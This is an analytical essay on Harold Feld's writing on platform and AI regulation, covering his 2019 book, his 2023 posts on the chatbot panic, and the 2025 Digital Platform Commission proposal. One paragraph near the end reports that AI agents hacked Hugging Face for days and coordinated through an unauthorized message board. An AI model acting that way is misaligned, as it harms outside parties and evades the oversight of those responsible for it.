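# Harold Feld's writing on AI regulation

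## Harold Feld, Public Knowledge and the 2019 case for a platform regulator

Harold Feld is an American communications lawyer and the senior vice president of Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group in Washington that works on copyright, telecommunications and the internet. He has written much more about telephones, broadband and radio spectrum than about artificial intelligence, and his AI writing takes most of its ideas from that work. It includes blog posts from 2023 about the alarm over chatbots, a 2025 proposal with Lisa Macpherson for a federal Digital Platform Commission, and a 2025 argument that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) cannot override state AI laws. It builds on his 2019 book about Google, Facebook, Amazon and similar companies.

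Feld studied at Princeton and Boston University Law School, clerked for the D.C. Court of Appeals and practiced at the law firm Covington & Burling, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Harold Feld Bio* (2013). He then spent almost ten years at the Media Access Project, a public interest law firm. When Public Knowledge hired him, its president and co-founder, Gigi Sohn, said he would be the group's lead attorney before the FCC and in the courts.

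Feld publishes on the group's website and on a blog, Tales of the Sausage Factory, which covers media and telecom policy from a progressive point of view. According to *Harold Feld*, a profile by the think tank ITIF, Senator Dick Durbin praised the blog in 2007 for helping people understand the effects of FCC decisions. Feld usually writes about the FCC. The Benton Institute's list of Feld's articles, also titled *Harold Feld*, includes one on the agency's role in AI, along with others on spectrum sharing, broadband maps and discrimination in internet service.

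### What the FCC regulates

Congress created the FCC in 1934 to bring telephones and radio under one regulator. It is an expert agency, a body with specialist staff that Congress empowers to write and enforce detailed rules for one field. The Communications Act divides that field into titles, and the agency's power varies among them. The Congressional Research Service's *Stepping In* (2025), a legal report for members of Congress, describes the FCC's authority over telecommunications services (Title II), radio transmissions (Title III) and cable (Title VI) as "express and expansive".

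A telecommunications service, such as landline telephone service, transmits information of the user's choosing "without change in the form or content" and is offered "for a fee directly to the public". The Act defines an information service as offering "a capability for generating, acquiring, storing, transforming, processing, retrieving" or otherwise using information "via telecommunications". Home broadband is currently classified as an information service. The FCC has changed its position on this classification, but a federal appeals court held in 2025 that the agency must treat broadband as an information service.

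The label matters because Title II lets the FCC treat a company as a common carrier, a business that must serve everyone on reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms. Information services fall under Title I, which gives the agency little direct power. The Congressional Research Service illustrates the difference with net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. In 2018 the FCC moved broadband from Title II to Title I and dropped most of its net neutrality rules. This left the agency with much less authority over broadband, though the wires and customers were the same. The distinction between the two titles matters again in the later dispute over state AI laws.

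### Why platforms, and why not antitrust alone

Social networks, search engines and online marketplaces run on networks that the FCC oversees, but no agency is responsible for supervising these platforms as a group. In *The Case for the Digital Platform Act*, Feld (2019) proposed that Congress make one agency responsible for the whole platform sector, as the FCC is for communications. Feld calls this sector-specific regulation.

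A platform regulator needs a defined sector. Feld's book defines a digital platform as a service that reaches its users over the internet and brings together two or more groups, such as buyers and sellers. At least one side must be open to the public, whose members can play several roles. (The same person may shop, write reviews and sell on Amazon.) The service must also have strong network effects, meaning that each new user makes it more valuable to the rest. A broadcaster's value grows roughly in line with its audience, *N*. Value grows with *N*² where any user can reach any other, as on the telephone, and with 2 to the power *N* where users can form groups of any size. Going from 10 users to 20 doubles the first figure, quadruples the second and multiplies the third by about a thousand. These are rules of thumb, and a real company's value is unlikely to follow them for long, but they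 explain why Feld counts YouTube as a platform but not Netflix, which buys or makes programs and shows them to subscribers, much as the cable channel HBO does.

Feld rejects the common view that only natural monopolies or public utilities deserve their own regulator. He points out that Congress set up the Securities and Exchange Commission after the crash of 1929 and passed the first federal food and drug law in 1906, although neither industry lacked competitors. The book's main legal authority is *Munn v. Illinois* (1876), in which the Supreme Court let Illinois regulate privately built grain elevators because the business had become "affected with the public interest". *Munn* is weak support for this point, since the nine elevator firms fixed their prices together and the Court called them a "virtual monopoly". Taxis, another of Feld's examples, support it better, because cities regulate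 fares to protect a passenger who cannot haggle in a locked cab, however many other cabs are on the street.

In Feld's account, antitrust law, unlike regulation, applies only after a company has done something wrong, and it does not forbid a monopoly that a company won fairly. It also starts over with each case. The Justice Department sued AT&T repeatedly in the twentieth century and had to prove the company's monopoly power every time. When the FCC finds a carrier dominant, however, the finding stands until the carrier shows that the market has changed. Antitrust also does not address harassment, disinformation or products designed to be addictive, all of which Feld wants a platform regulator to consider.

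The best-known part of the book is Feld's reply to a popular 2019 proposal to break up the largest companies. He warns of a "starfish problem", named for the way some starfish, when torn apart, grow into several new ones. Separating Facebook from Instagram and WhatsApp would likely produce three dominant companies, one each in social networking, photo sharing and messaging. They might compete, but they might equally stay out of each other's markets, or one might take the others' users through the same network effects that built Facebook. Feld cites the breakup of AT&T as a precedent. In the 1980s, a court divided AT&T's local network among seven regional companies and barred them from selling long-distance service. After Congress and the FCC lifted the restrictions, the regional companies absorbed their long-distance rivals. Feld would still let the regulator order a breakup as a last resort,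 with continuing rules to stop the separated companies from becoming dominant again.

### Measuring dominance by the cost of exclusion

Some of the book's rules would apply only to dominant platforms, so the regulator needs a way to identify them. Market share is a poor test because Facebook competes with a messaging app in one respect and a news site in another, and lawyers can argue for years about which market it is in. Feld suggests judging dominance by how much a person or a business would lose if shut out of the platform.

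The measure comes from two scholars, Rahul Tongia and Ernest Wilson. Take the total value of the network and divide it by the number of people outside it:

cost of exclusion = *V*(*n*) / (*N* − *n*)

Here *N* is everyone who might use the service, *n* is the number who do, and *V*(*n*) is the network's value under whichever growth rule fits. Suppose 100 people could join and value grows with the square of membership. With 20 members, the cost of exclusion is 400 divided by 80, or 5 for each outsider. With 50 members it is 50, with 80 it is 320, and with 95 it is 1,805. The cost is highest for the last few people outside the network, such as those without a telephone when nearly everyone else has one.

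Feld would presume a platform dominant once it reaches half of its potential users. The arithmetic gives that threshold some support. Each member's share of the network's value, *V*(*n*) / *n*, equals the cost of exclusion exactly when the number of members, *n*, is half the number of potential users, *N*, whatever the growth rule. Above that point, the cost of exclusion is greater than each member's share. Feld, following Tongia and Wilson, describes a "phase shift" at 50 percent, but this overstates the change, because the two curves cross there without a sudden jump. Below 50 percent, the regulator would decide case by case, and could treat a smaller network such as Twitter as dominant for some purposes if it gave unique access to officials or reporters.

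Deciding whom to count in *N*, the denominator, is harder. For an auction site, Feld counts only people who want to buy or sell at auction, not everyone with a broadband connection. A well-advised company will argue for the larger number, so the old dispute over market definition will continue as a dispute over whom to count.

### Borrowing from the telephone company

Most of the tools in the book have a history in communications law. Feld sees them as a set from which the regulator would choose, and few platforms would be subject to all of them.

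| Rule for telephone, broadcast or cable companies | Counterpart for platforms |
|---|---|
| Customers keep their phone number when they change carrier | Users take their data to a rival and can make the old platform delete it |
| Any maker's telephone plugs into a standard jack | Rival software connects through open programming interfaces, where the regulator requires them |
| One owner may reach only a set share of the national television audience | A company may hold only a set share of a market, for example 30 percent of digital advertising |
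| Cable operators may not withhold their own channels from satellite rivals | Dominant platforms may not favor their own products in search and recommendations |
| Phone companies may not exploit what competitors must tell them | Platforms may not exploit what their sellers must tell them |

The last row shows how the translation works. Feld imagines a small firm that sells burglar alarms. The alarm has to call a monitoring center over the customer's phone line, so the firm must tell the phone company who the customer is and often how the device works. The phone company can then count the alarm firm's customers, judge whether the business is worth entering, copy the technology, and even call the new customer with a better offer before the alarm firm has started service.

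The FCC prohibited this with rules on what it calls customer proprietary network information. The phone company could use the alarm firm's information only to connect the alarm. If a customer asked it to send account information to a competitor, it had to comply. Congress made these rules law in 1996.

Amazon's position is like the phone company's, and an independent merchant's is like the alarm firm's. Amazon handles the merchant's sales, so it can see which products are doing well. Press reports had accused it of using that knowledge to develop competing products, and the European Union's antitrust authority was investigating. Under the borrowed rule, Amazon could still collect the data its service needs and use it to process payments, pass the money on and keep dangerous goods off the site. It could not use the data to design or promote a rival product.

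An outsider cannot easily tell whether Amazon is obeying, so Feld proposes audits, regular reports in which the company certifies its compliance, and a right for injured parties to sue for a fixed minimum sum. Telephone regulators had more tools. They set many of the phone companies' prices and could inspect their books, and state commissions heard complaints. Feld concedes that such price-setting is "entirely impractical" for platforms, so a new regulator would have to build much of its inspection capacity from scratch.

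### The missing wire

The main objection to a platform regulator is that nobody owns the only route to a search engine or a shop. The phone company, by contrast, owned the only wire into the house, and a competitor who could not use it could not do business. Google put the argument as "competition is only a click away".

Feld replies that being able to switch platforms with a click does little to weaken a large network. Easy switching also lets users of small platforms move to the big one, and network effects push them that way. A large user base now protects a dominant platform much as control of the physical wire once protected network owners. Most people do not really switch, since someone who spends an evening on Twitch instead of YouTube remains a user of both, and both keep collecting data. The companies best placed to challenge a dominant platform are growing ones in neighboring businesses,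 and dominant platforms buy them, as Facebook bought Instagram and WhatsApp.

This is a persuasive answer to the claim that platforms need no special oversight, but it gives less support to the individual tools, as Feld admits. Common carriage mostly does not suit platforms, because a telephone network should treat every call alike, but a search engine that treated every page alike would be useless. That leaves a narrower ban on self-dealing, and the book's history of cable television shows how such bans can fail. A 1992 law barred cable operators from withholding their channels from satellite competitors. This worked reasonably well, partly because regulators could compare the contracts on offer with contracts elsewhere. The law also barred operators from discriminating against independent channels, but that rule achieved almost nothing because an operator could always find some other reason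 to turn a channel down.

Search rankings look much more like the second case. In the book, Feld proposes "black-box testing", in which the agency or a neutral party runs trial queries to detect favoritism without exposing the code. It is unclear whether this would work on systems that change constantly and tailor results to each user, so he would also let complainants bring other evidence.

### The call for an AI agency before ChatGPT

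The book leaves open which agency should regulate platforms. Feld considers the Federal Trade Commission (the general consumer protection and competition agency), an enlarged FCC and a new body. He finds the new body the "cleanest" solution in many ways, but advises Congress to write the law first and choose the agency afterwards. Public Knowledge's launch statement, however, presented the book as a case for "establishing a new federal agency".

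By then Public Knowledge had already asked for a federal authority on AI. Its general counsel, Ryan Clough, published *The Inevitability of AI Law & Policy* on 31 October 2018 (Branigan, 2018, *Advocates Call For New US Federal Authority On Artificial Intelligence*). Clough worried that AI would misjudge people with little power and little means of redress. In Public Knowledge's summary, the proposed authority would have five tasks: supporting existing regulators and handling problems that cut across their fields, protecting public values when government buys or uses AI, bringing AI practitioners into the civil service, finding gaps in the law, and coordinating American policy abroad. Clough wanted a center of expertise for the rest of government, whereas Feld wanted a regulator that would enforce its own rules against companies.

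OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, four years after Clough's paper. On 16 May 2023, Public Knowledge sent the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy and technology its *Submission for the Hearing Record* (2023), signed by Charlotte Slaiman, the group's competition policy director. The letter cites both Clough and Feld's book and combines their proposals: existing agencies should enforce current law against fraudulent or discriminatory AI products, and Congress should create a "new expert authority" on AI inside the digital platform regulator that the group already wanted. The demand for an agency was therefore not a reaction to chatbots. The proposals fit together only loosely, though, because Feld's 2019 definition requires a market with at least two sides and a public that interacts across it, and a chatbot answering one person's questions has neither.

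## 2023: the panic over chatbots and the technical uses of AI it ignored

Feld published "AI Policy and the Uncanny Valley Freakout" on the website of Public Knowledge on 29 June 2023, six weeks after the group's letter to the Senate. Editorials were calling for AI regulation almost daily, senators of both parties agreed that new laws were needed, and Google and Microsoft were inviting the government to regulate them. Feld welcomed the debate but thought fear was driving it, and wrote that "freakouts do not generally produce good policy outcomes".

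### How the alarm shaped the proposals

The uncanny valley is the unease people feel at something almost but not quite human. Feld uses the term to explain the reaction to ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E. People had long put up with clumsy robocalls and laughed at machine translation. Now software could produce writing and art that passed, at a casual glance, for a person's, though most people had thought creative work was beyond machines. Technology companies and the press claimed, as usual, that the new product would change everything, and stories about extinction, mass unemployment and manipulative robots began to sound plausible. *AI Policy and the Uncanny Valley Freakout*, Feld's version for the blog Wetmachine, is ruder about the panic. He writes there that a chatbot "starts hitting on people" and everyone decides that humanity is doomed.

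Feld uses the proposals of that spring to show that people who fear imitation tend to propose rules about imitation. His colleague Nicholas Garcia had noticed that one of the first demands was for stronger copyright in training data, which would require developers to buy licenses for the writing and art their models learn from. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted the government to license developers. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* quoted legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who was "a little perplexed" by Altman's plan because it did not match existing law. OpenAI's proposals dealt mainly with artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, meaning AI that would equal or surpass people at nearly everything.

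Feld objects that the developer in all these proposals is a company with billions of dollars, enormous datasets and vast computing power. Such a company can afford to license content and run long safety tests, but a university laboratory usually cannot. Brookings' commentary *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024) raises the same concern. It rejects developer licensing as "impractical and anti-competitive" but calls for a dedicated regulator to set and enforce standards.

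Feld calls the AI that the panic over chatbots ignored "insanely boring technical" AI, or IBT AI, such as a program that assigns radio channels. It does not learn from people's creative work or imitate people. It may use the same underlying technology as a chatbot, so Feld distinguishes the two by their inputs and outputs. If rules designed for chatbots covered everything called AI, they would impose costs meant for OpenAI on small research tools. If they covered only AI that imitates people, nobody would oversee IBT AI, which can also do serious harm.

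Of these two dangers, neglect looks harder to avoid. American copyright does not protect bare facts, so a developer who trains on signal measurements would owe nothing under a duty to license copyrighted works. Feld's warning about royalties applies only to a broader rule that charges for all training data. A licensing law could likewise exempt small or narrow systems, but the exemption would cover harmful systems as well as harmless ones.

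Policy writers more often divide AI into predictive systems, which estimate or classify, and generative ones, which produce text or images. According to *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025), some think generative AI needs entirely new laws and institutions, while others would rather adapt existing laws. Feld does not fit neatly into either group, because he wants a new institution but largely for systems that have nothing to do with chatbots.

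### Radio networks, medicine and earth science

Feld's first example is mobile networks. Demand for wireless service keeps rising, but nobody can make more radio spectrum, so carriers have to fit more traffic into what they have. A phone's signal reaches the tower partly by bouncing off walls and other surfaces, and temperature, humidity and sunlight slightly alter those paths. A neural network can learn the pattern and correct for it. The corrections are tiny, but Feld expects them to add up to "huge increases in wireless capacity" across millions of phones.

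Engineers took the idea seriously. At a workshop in July 2023, Ness Shroff of Ohio State University spoke of "thousands of control knobs" in a base station, Radio World reported. Rosenworcel told the same audience that a large carrier's network can generate several million performance measurements a minute, far more than technicians could read (*Remarks of FCC Chairwoman Jessica Rosenworcel*, 2023). She also described a contest run by the Pentagon's research agency, in which radios using AI competed to manage the airwaves in real time. The contest showed that the idea could work in a trial, but not that it could work on a commercial network with millions of customers.

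Phones travel with their owners, however, so a network that learns to predict signals may also learn people's movements. Feld adds that similar analysis might reveal activity on classified government networks from traffic on neighboring frequencies, or show a saboteur where to attack. Rules about paying writers or labeling fake voices would not address these risks. Feld wants engineers to address them during design, when prevention is often fairly easy. For instance, a network needs an exact location to deliver a message, but it does not have to share that location with anyone who doesn't need it.

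In medicine, Feld wants AI that analyzes tumors, helps develop drugs and fits treatment to the individual patient, and he wants universities to be able to build it. A licensing system designed for large chatbot companies could shut universities out. Medical AI also carries a hidden risk because its training records come mostly from people with health insurance. Those records may not show how treatment works differently by gender, ethnicity or life history. Individual treatment depends on those differences, so a tool trained on the records could work worst for the patients doctors already know least about.

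This is the most persuasive part of the post. How human a system seems is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. A chatbot that checks patients in at the front desk may be unsettling but fairly safe under supervision, while a dull program that ranks treatments may discriminate without anyone noticing. But the treatment example doesn't fit neatly into Feld's category. Doctors and nurses write patient histories, so a system that learns from them does learn from human writing, though not from art. Feld also classes software that replaces radiologists as uncanny, although reading a scan involves no conversation and is unlikely to unsettle a patient.

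Feld's last example is earth science. Sensors now collect huge amounts of data about the planet, which AI can use to forecast dangerous weather or the path of a wildfire. Even a small improvement can save lives. The main risk is error, whether from poor data or from someone biasing the results for ideological reasons, and whole communities may act on a wrong forecast. Rules against imitation would not help, since a forecast can be wrong without misleading anyone about who made it. Government agencies and university groups do much of this work, so they would also bear the cost of rules written for giant companies. Feld mostly raises questions here, such as who should have access to the underlying data. Weather forecasts can at least be checked against the actual weather within days, which is not true of many medical tools.

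### Why an agency and not a statute

The examples need different safeguards, and Feld doubts that Congress could foresee them all in one law. Feld thinks general laws work well where legislators can draw a clear line or ordinary judges can work out the details over time. AI in technical fields calls for specialist judgment and someone who can respond when people find new ways to abuse a tool. Feld still wants Congress to pass narrow laws for particular problems, but would leave the rest to an expert agency, as in Feld's 2019 book on platforms.

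The argument for expertise is convincing, but it leaves open how many agencies there should be. The FCC already regulates wireless networks, and the Food and Drug Administration reviews many medical devices. At the Senate hearing in May, IBM executive Christina Montgomery defended a more conventional approach than Altman's, Understanding AI reported. If tumor analysis and spectrum management have so little in common, their differences are a reason to leave each with the regulator that knows the field. Two weeks after the post, Feld described what one existing agency could do.

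### Three tasks for the FCC

On 13 July 2023 the FCC and the National Science Foundation held a half-day workshop on AI in communications. The agenda in the FCC's *The Federal Communications Commission and the National Science Foundation Announce July 13* (2023) lists Feld on the first panel. He was the only panelist from an advocacy group, and the others came from Intel, Ericsson, the cable industry's research laboratory and two universities.

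In *What is the FCC's Role in Artificial Intelligence?*, the prepared text of the talk, Feld says the FCC should do what it has always done with new communications technology, which is to encourage new tools while keeping the network running. Hundreds of millions of people rely on these networks around the clock, so they can't be allowed to fail the way a laboratory experiment can.

The FCC should also make competitors coordinate when one network's problems affect another, by developing common standards or sometimes by requiring companies to share information. For example, Randall Berry of Northwestern University told the panel that AI can help users share spectrum only if it has data on how current users behave, which they may not want to hand over, according to Radio World.

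The remaining task is to protect users and make sure everyone benefits, starting while engineers are still designing the tools. Feld warned that a network that can direct traffic for efficiency could also favor some traffic for business reasons. All of this concerns AI inside networks that the FCC already oversees, and doesn't imply that the agency has power over AI in general.

Feld urged the FCC to write rules against misuse now, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Artificial Intelligence for Spectrum Sharing ‘Not Far Off,’ Says FCC Chair Rosenworcel* (2023). Commissioner Nathan Simington warned the same workshop that solutions to problems that do not exist yet may "be worse than the disease". In his prepared text, Feld answers that view with two episodes from telephone history that illustrate the difference between optimism and what he calls "reckless cheerleading".

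### GPS and the privacy rules that the FCC declined to write

911 dispatchers could locate callers on landlines but not on mobile phones. According to Feld, the FCC fixed this "around 2007-ish" by requiring GPS in every phone. The people in the room were thinking about getting ambulances to callers, and Feld says "No one thought about the privacy implications of this". Phone apps later collected and sold people's locations. Feld suggests that a few consumer advocates in the room might have changed the outcome.

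The FCC's records don't match this account. Its location rules date from 1996 and at first allowed, in practice, only methods that worked from the carrier's network, such as triangulating the phone's signal. The FCC's *Wireless Radio Services; Compatibility With Enhanced 911 Emergency Calling Systems* (1999) gave carriers the option of using phones that could help locate themselves. Carriers that chose this option had to locate 67 percent of calls within 50 meters, while those that relied on their networks were allowed 100 meters. The FCC described its rules as "technologically and competitively neutral" and required carriers using the handset method to have suitable phones in the hands of 95 percent of their customers by the end of 2005. Even when the agency later decided to phase out the looser standard, carriers could still choose their technology, as Ford reported in *FCC to sunset network-based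 accuracy rules for 911 service*.

Feld's mistake about privacy matters more. Congress considered privacy in 1999, when it barred carriers from using or disclosing a caller's location without the customer's "express prior authorization". In November 2000 the wireless industry's trade association, CTIA, asked the FCC for rules to implement this requirement. The advocacy group EPIC, in its *Reply Comments of Electronic Privacy Information Center*, congratulated the industry and asked for rules that would also bind companies other than carriers.

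The FCC refused CTIA's request in 2002. Its majority did not want to "artificially constrain the still-developing market for location-based services", as quoted in RCR Wireless News' *FCC turns down CTIA’s location privacy request*. Copps dissented in *Statement of Commissioner Michael J. Copps*. Companies disagreed about whether a customer's consent could be implied, and one denied that the nearest cell tower counted as location information. Copps asked whether the majority planned to settle such questions in piecemeal decisions "after consumer privacy has been violated".

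That is roughly what happened. In 2024 the FCC took action against AT&T, Verizon and others because outsiders could get customers' locations from data companies that had contracts with the carriers, according to Roll Call's *Supreme Court sides with FCC power in forfeiture process* (2026). The penalties for AT&T and Verizon exceeded $100 million. The two carriers challenged them, and on 4 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court (2026) upheld the FCC's power to issue such penalties. The companies do not have to pay until after a jury trial, as Inside Global Tech's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC Authority to Levy Fines Against Cellphone Carriers* (2026) explains. The FCC brought the case under its rules on customer proprietary network information, the same rules that Feld's book had borrowed for platforms.

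The corrected history supports Feld's advice to settle privacy early, but it undermines Feld's explanation of what went wrong. Advocates did speak up, and the industry supported them. The expert agency had a clear law to apply and chose not to write rules. This is a problem for anyone who wants an expert agency to regulate AI, because a new regulator could have every power Feld asks for and still decide to wait. Rules for carriers alone also would not have covered the phone apps that Feld complains about. The parallel with AI in mobile networks is close, since those tools may also gather location data for a good purpose that someone later exploits for another.

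### Outages on sunny days

The other episode concerns reliability. Telephone companies adopted internet technology, which let them divide a network into parts run by competing providers. This brought new services and more competition, but also "sunny day outages", failures not caused by weather that can spread across several states. Finding the fault could take hours or days, because no company understood the whole network or was responsible for it. Feld blames people who insisted that the FCC should not even look into the change, for fear of scaring away innovation. The agency stepped in only after things had gone wrong, and then set basic standards that made specific people responsible for keeping the network running.

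Feld names no particular outage and gives no dates or figures, so this account is harder to check than the one about GPS. Its reasoning applies fairly well to AI. If several companies' AI tools adjust connected networks at once, each may make sensible changes that together cause a failure no one can trace. But the failures Feld describes came from complexity and divided responsibility, without any AI, and AI might also make them rarer. Rosenworcel hoped that it would find and repair faults before customers noticed. The FCC has good reason to ask who will be responsible for a fault, but it can't estimate from Feld's account how often AI will cause one.

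### Panic as a reason to wait

Grady and Castro (2023) had also diagnosed a panic. Their report, *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, which ITIF promoted in May, describes a cycle in which fear of a new technology rises, peaks and fades as people get used to it. Nineteenth-century newspapers blamed cheap novels for suicides, and in 1927 a physician blamed the jazz age for tooth decay. Grady and Castro thought fear of generative AI was still rising, and advised policymakers to "hit pause" on laws aimed at the technology until the cycle had ended.

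Grady and Castro agree with Feld on a good deal. They want any new rules to address actual harms, and they criticize European lawmakers for singling out generative AI when the EU's AI Act had been sorting risks by use. They disagree with him about timing. Feld thinks bad designs become very hard to correct, whereas Grady and Castro expect many fears never to come true and society to adapt to the rest.

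Their history is too selective to support that advice. They chose printed books, recorded sound and film, creative technologies whose critics now mostly look foolish, and left out technologies whose critics were right, such as mobile phone location. The FCC's reason for waiting in 2002 was much like theirs in 2023, and the harm still occurred. One of their cases also suggests that adaptation can require conflict. The American musicians' union banned its members from recording in 1942 and ended the ban only in return for royalties. Their pause covers only laws aimed at generative AI, so it doesn't address most of the technical systems that worry Feld. Simington's objection is the better argument for delay, because a bad rule can be as hard to undo as a bad design.

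### The catastrophe that Feld set aside

Like Grady and Castro, Feld was impatient with talk of AI destroying humanity. In the June post, Feld paraphrases Mark MacCarthy, a professor who writes on technology policy, in support of paying less attention to what Feld calls "dramatic but highly unlikely AI apocalypse scenarios". Feld gives no reason for thinking such scenarios unlikely. In the July remarks, Feld recalled that before ChatGPT "some billionaire" would occasionally warn that AI was going to kill everyone.

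By then, many scientists were also giving that warning. Goudarzi (2023) reported on 30 May that more than 350 researchers, executives and others had signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Altman and Geoffrey Hinton, a scientist whose work helped lead to modern AI.

Feld's dismissal has since become harder to defend. In 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They used an unauthorized message board to coordinate the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an inquiry for the AI evaluation group METR. One of the investigators, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major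 warning shot".

In 2023 Feld treated proposals for "aligning, restraining, or forestalling" very advanced AI as a product of the freakout. Within three years restraint had become a practical problem, although the attack was not an apocalypse and does not show how likely one is. Feld sorted AI by what it learns from and whether it imitates people, which leaves out how much it can do on its own. The incident therefore fits neither of Feld's categories. The agents were dangerous because of what they did, however human they seemed, and they were not a dull tool for one technical job. Feld's case for oversight holds up better than Feld's estimate of risk, because the proposed agency was meant to respond to dangers that lawmakers had failed to foresee.

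Feld's Wetmachine blog lists only the June and July posts under AI. Public Knowledge published more on the subject up to March 2024, but most of its other blog posts dealt with copyright, imitated voices, disinformation and similar problems of generative AI, and it also paid little attention to technical uses of AI.

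## 2025: the proposal for a Digital Platform Commission

On 14 April 2025, Public Knowledge published *Building the Digital Platform Commission*, a paper by Feld and Lisa Macpherson, the group's policy director. Feld's 2019 book had left open which agency should regulate platforms. Feld and Macpherson want Congress to pass a new law and create a Digital Platform Commission to enforce it.

They drew on listening sessions and a workshop of 25 experts from law, technology, policy and academia, according to Public Knowledge. The workshop took place in July 2024. Participants included Julie Cohen, a law professor at Georgetown, and Tom Wheeler, a former FCC chairman, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *Public Knowledge Pushes for Digital Platform Regulator* (2025). Wheeler already favored a new agency. In 2020, he and two other former officials argued that antitrust enforcement was not enough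 and proposed a body like the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, according to Axios' *Former government officials argue for a new tech agency* (2020). With participants like him, the workshop is better evidence of how to design a regulator than of whether the country needs one.

### What the commission would do

The commission would resemble the FCC, where five members vote on rules and no more than three may come from one party. It would have broad powers over competition and consumer protection, and a research staff to develop expertise and set standards. It could impose remedies, check whether companies comply, and take them to court itself, whereas the FCC must rely on the Justice Department to sue a company that refuses to pay a fine.

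Public Knowledge's *Digital Regulator Proposal* (2024), an unsigned factsheet, gives a fuller list of tools. The regulator would test and audit algorithms for discrimination and hidden self-dealing. It could require platforms to work with rival services, and it would restrict acquisitions by dominant platforms, including purchases of companies that are not direct competitors.

Workshop participants broadly agreed that a new regulator needed the power to write rules, enforce them and do research. They disagreed about privacy, which some wanted to leave with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Prem Trivedi of the think tank New America raised the same problem at the paper's launch on 28 April. He liked parts of the plan but thought it had to deal explicitly with privacy, content moderation and algorithmic fairness. Trivedi said Congress would have to clarify the FTC's powers over privacy and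 cybersecurity even with a strong new commission, according to New America's *Building a Better Big Tech Mouse Trap* (2025).

### Which AI it would cover

Public Knowledge's announcement of the paper does not mention AI, but Broadband Breakfast reported that the commission's powers would extend to generative AI. Public Knowledge had explained how in unsigned materials from May 2024. An FAQ, also titled *Digital Regulator Proposal*, treats AI as "both a tool and a digital platform" and names ChatGPT as a generative AI platform. Under the factsheet's proposal, the regulator would oversee the safety of AI platforms and other platforms' use of AI, but would only advise other agencies on AI in their own fields.

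Under that plan, the commission would regulate ChatGPT and the software that ranks posts on Facebook. It would leave a hospital's tumor-analysis program to the Food and Drug Administration and a carrier's tool for managing radio channels to the FCC.

In 2023, Feld complained that policymakers were preoccupied with chatbots and ignored "insanely boring technical" AI, yet the commission would have direct power over chatbots and a mostly advisory role on the technical systems. Its advice could still help an agency such as a medical regulator, which may have few people who understand neural networks, but the agency could ignore it.

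The definition of a platform had also loosened. Feld's book excluded Netflix, but the 2024 factsheet included it. The factsheet described platforms as "dominant online services open to the public", while the list of questions said the regulator would cover platforms of every size. Advocates can tolerate such differences, but a statute needs a consistent definition because a company's first defense would be that the commission has no power over it.

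### An illustrative case

An invented example shows how the commission might work. A large online shop offers an AI assistant that steers customers toward the shop's own brand. No customer would notice, because each sees only one conversation. The commission's researchers could send the assistant thousands of matched requests, much as in the black-box tests that Feld proposed for search engines. If it recommended the shop's own batteries 70 percent of the time, though independent reviewers rated them no better than three rival brands, the commission could publish the result and advise shops to disclose when an assistant is recommending their own goods.

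If the shops ignored the advice, the commission could propose a rule, take public comments and adopt a final version. A duty to disclose would protect consumers, so it would apply to small shops too. Public Knowledge writes that people "do not feel any better when cheated by a small company". A ban on favoring the house brand would be a competition rule, and would cover only companies powerful enough to distort the market. The commission would then repeat its tests, inspect company records and sue any shop that broke the rule.

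The FTC can already sue a company for deceiving customers. The new commission would add staff who look for deception before anyone complains, and it would write a rule that binds the whole industry. But a federal rule often takes more than a year to write, and a company might replace its AI model several times before the rule is finished. The rule would therefore have to describe the forbidden conduct without depending on how a particular model works.

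### Why a new agency

Feld and Macpherson admit that creating an agency under a new statute would be difficult, but consider it "better than either trying to extend an existing statute" or enlarging an existing agency. According to the 2024 list of questions, the FTC lacks experience with platforms and tends to act after harm has occurred, while an FCC with power over platforms might blur the line between regulating networks and regulating content, and might favor the network companies it has long overseen. Both agencies might lack the necessary expertise, and Public Knowledge expects a new body to cost less than retraining them.

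The point about the FCC is good, because broadband companies and platforms often want opposite things from a regulator. The point about expertise is weaker, since a new commission would begin with no staff and would have to recruit the same engineers that the FTC could hire. Public Knowledge gives no figures for the cost.

Two of the group's promises also conflict. Its invitation to the launch, *Building a Better Big Tech Mouse Trap*, presents "one agency to act as the cop on the beat" as an alternative to relying on several, but the FTC, the Justice Department and the states would keep their powers. Feld complains that legal protection is "scattered among a confusing number of agencies", yet this plan would add another. Companies could face two investigations of the same conduct unless the agencies agreed on who would take which case.

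Workshop participants also debated what kind of agency to create. Those who favored a commission thought commissions follow their procedures more carefully, especially when they include members of the minority party. An executive agency, under the president's direct control, might move faster but could have trouble sharing authority with other agencies. Some participants suggested a research body like the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which would publish standards and make the industry more transparent but have no formal enforcement power. In the battery example, such a body could run the tests and publish the 70 percent figure but could not force the shop to change what it does.

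### The Senate bills

Feld and Macpherson's proposal had a precedent in the Digital Platform Commission Act, which Senator Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, introduced on 12 May 2022. Broadband Breakfast also credits Senator Peter Welch of Vermont, but LegiScan's *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2022* (2022) lists Bennet as the only Senate sponsor. Welch joined when Bennet reintroduced the bill on 18 May 2023, two days after Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate hearing that he supported a new agency for AI, as Axios noted in *Bennet updates digital agency bill* (2023).

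The second version would create a five-member commission that could investigate companies, fine them and write rules. Certain platforms would have to audit their algorithms and publish assessments of possible harm, according to Akin Gump's *Reintroduction of the Digital Platform Commission Act* (2023). Bennet also widened the definition of a platform to include services that offer "content primarily generated by algorithmic processes", as Nextgov reported in *Senators Introduce Bill to Create Digital and AI Oversight Agency* (2023). This wording covers chatbots much more clearly than Feld's 2019 definition does.

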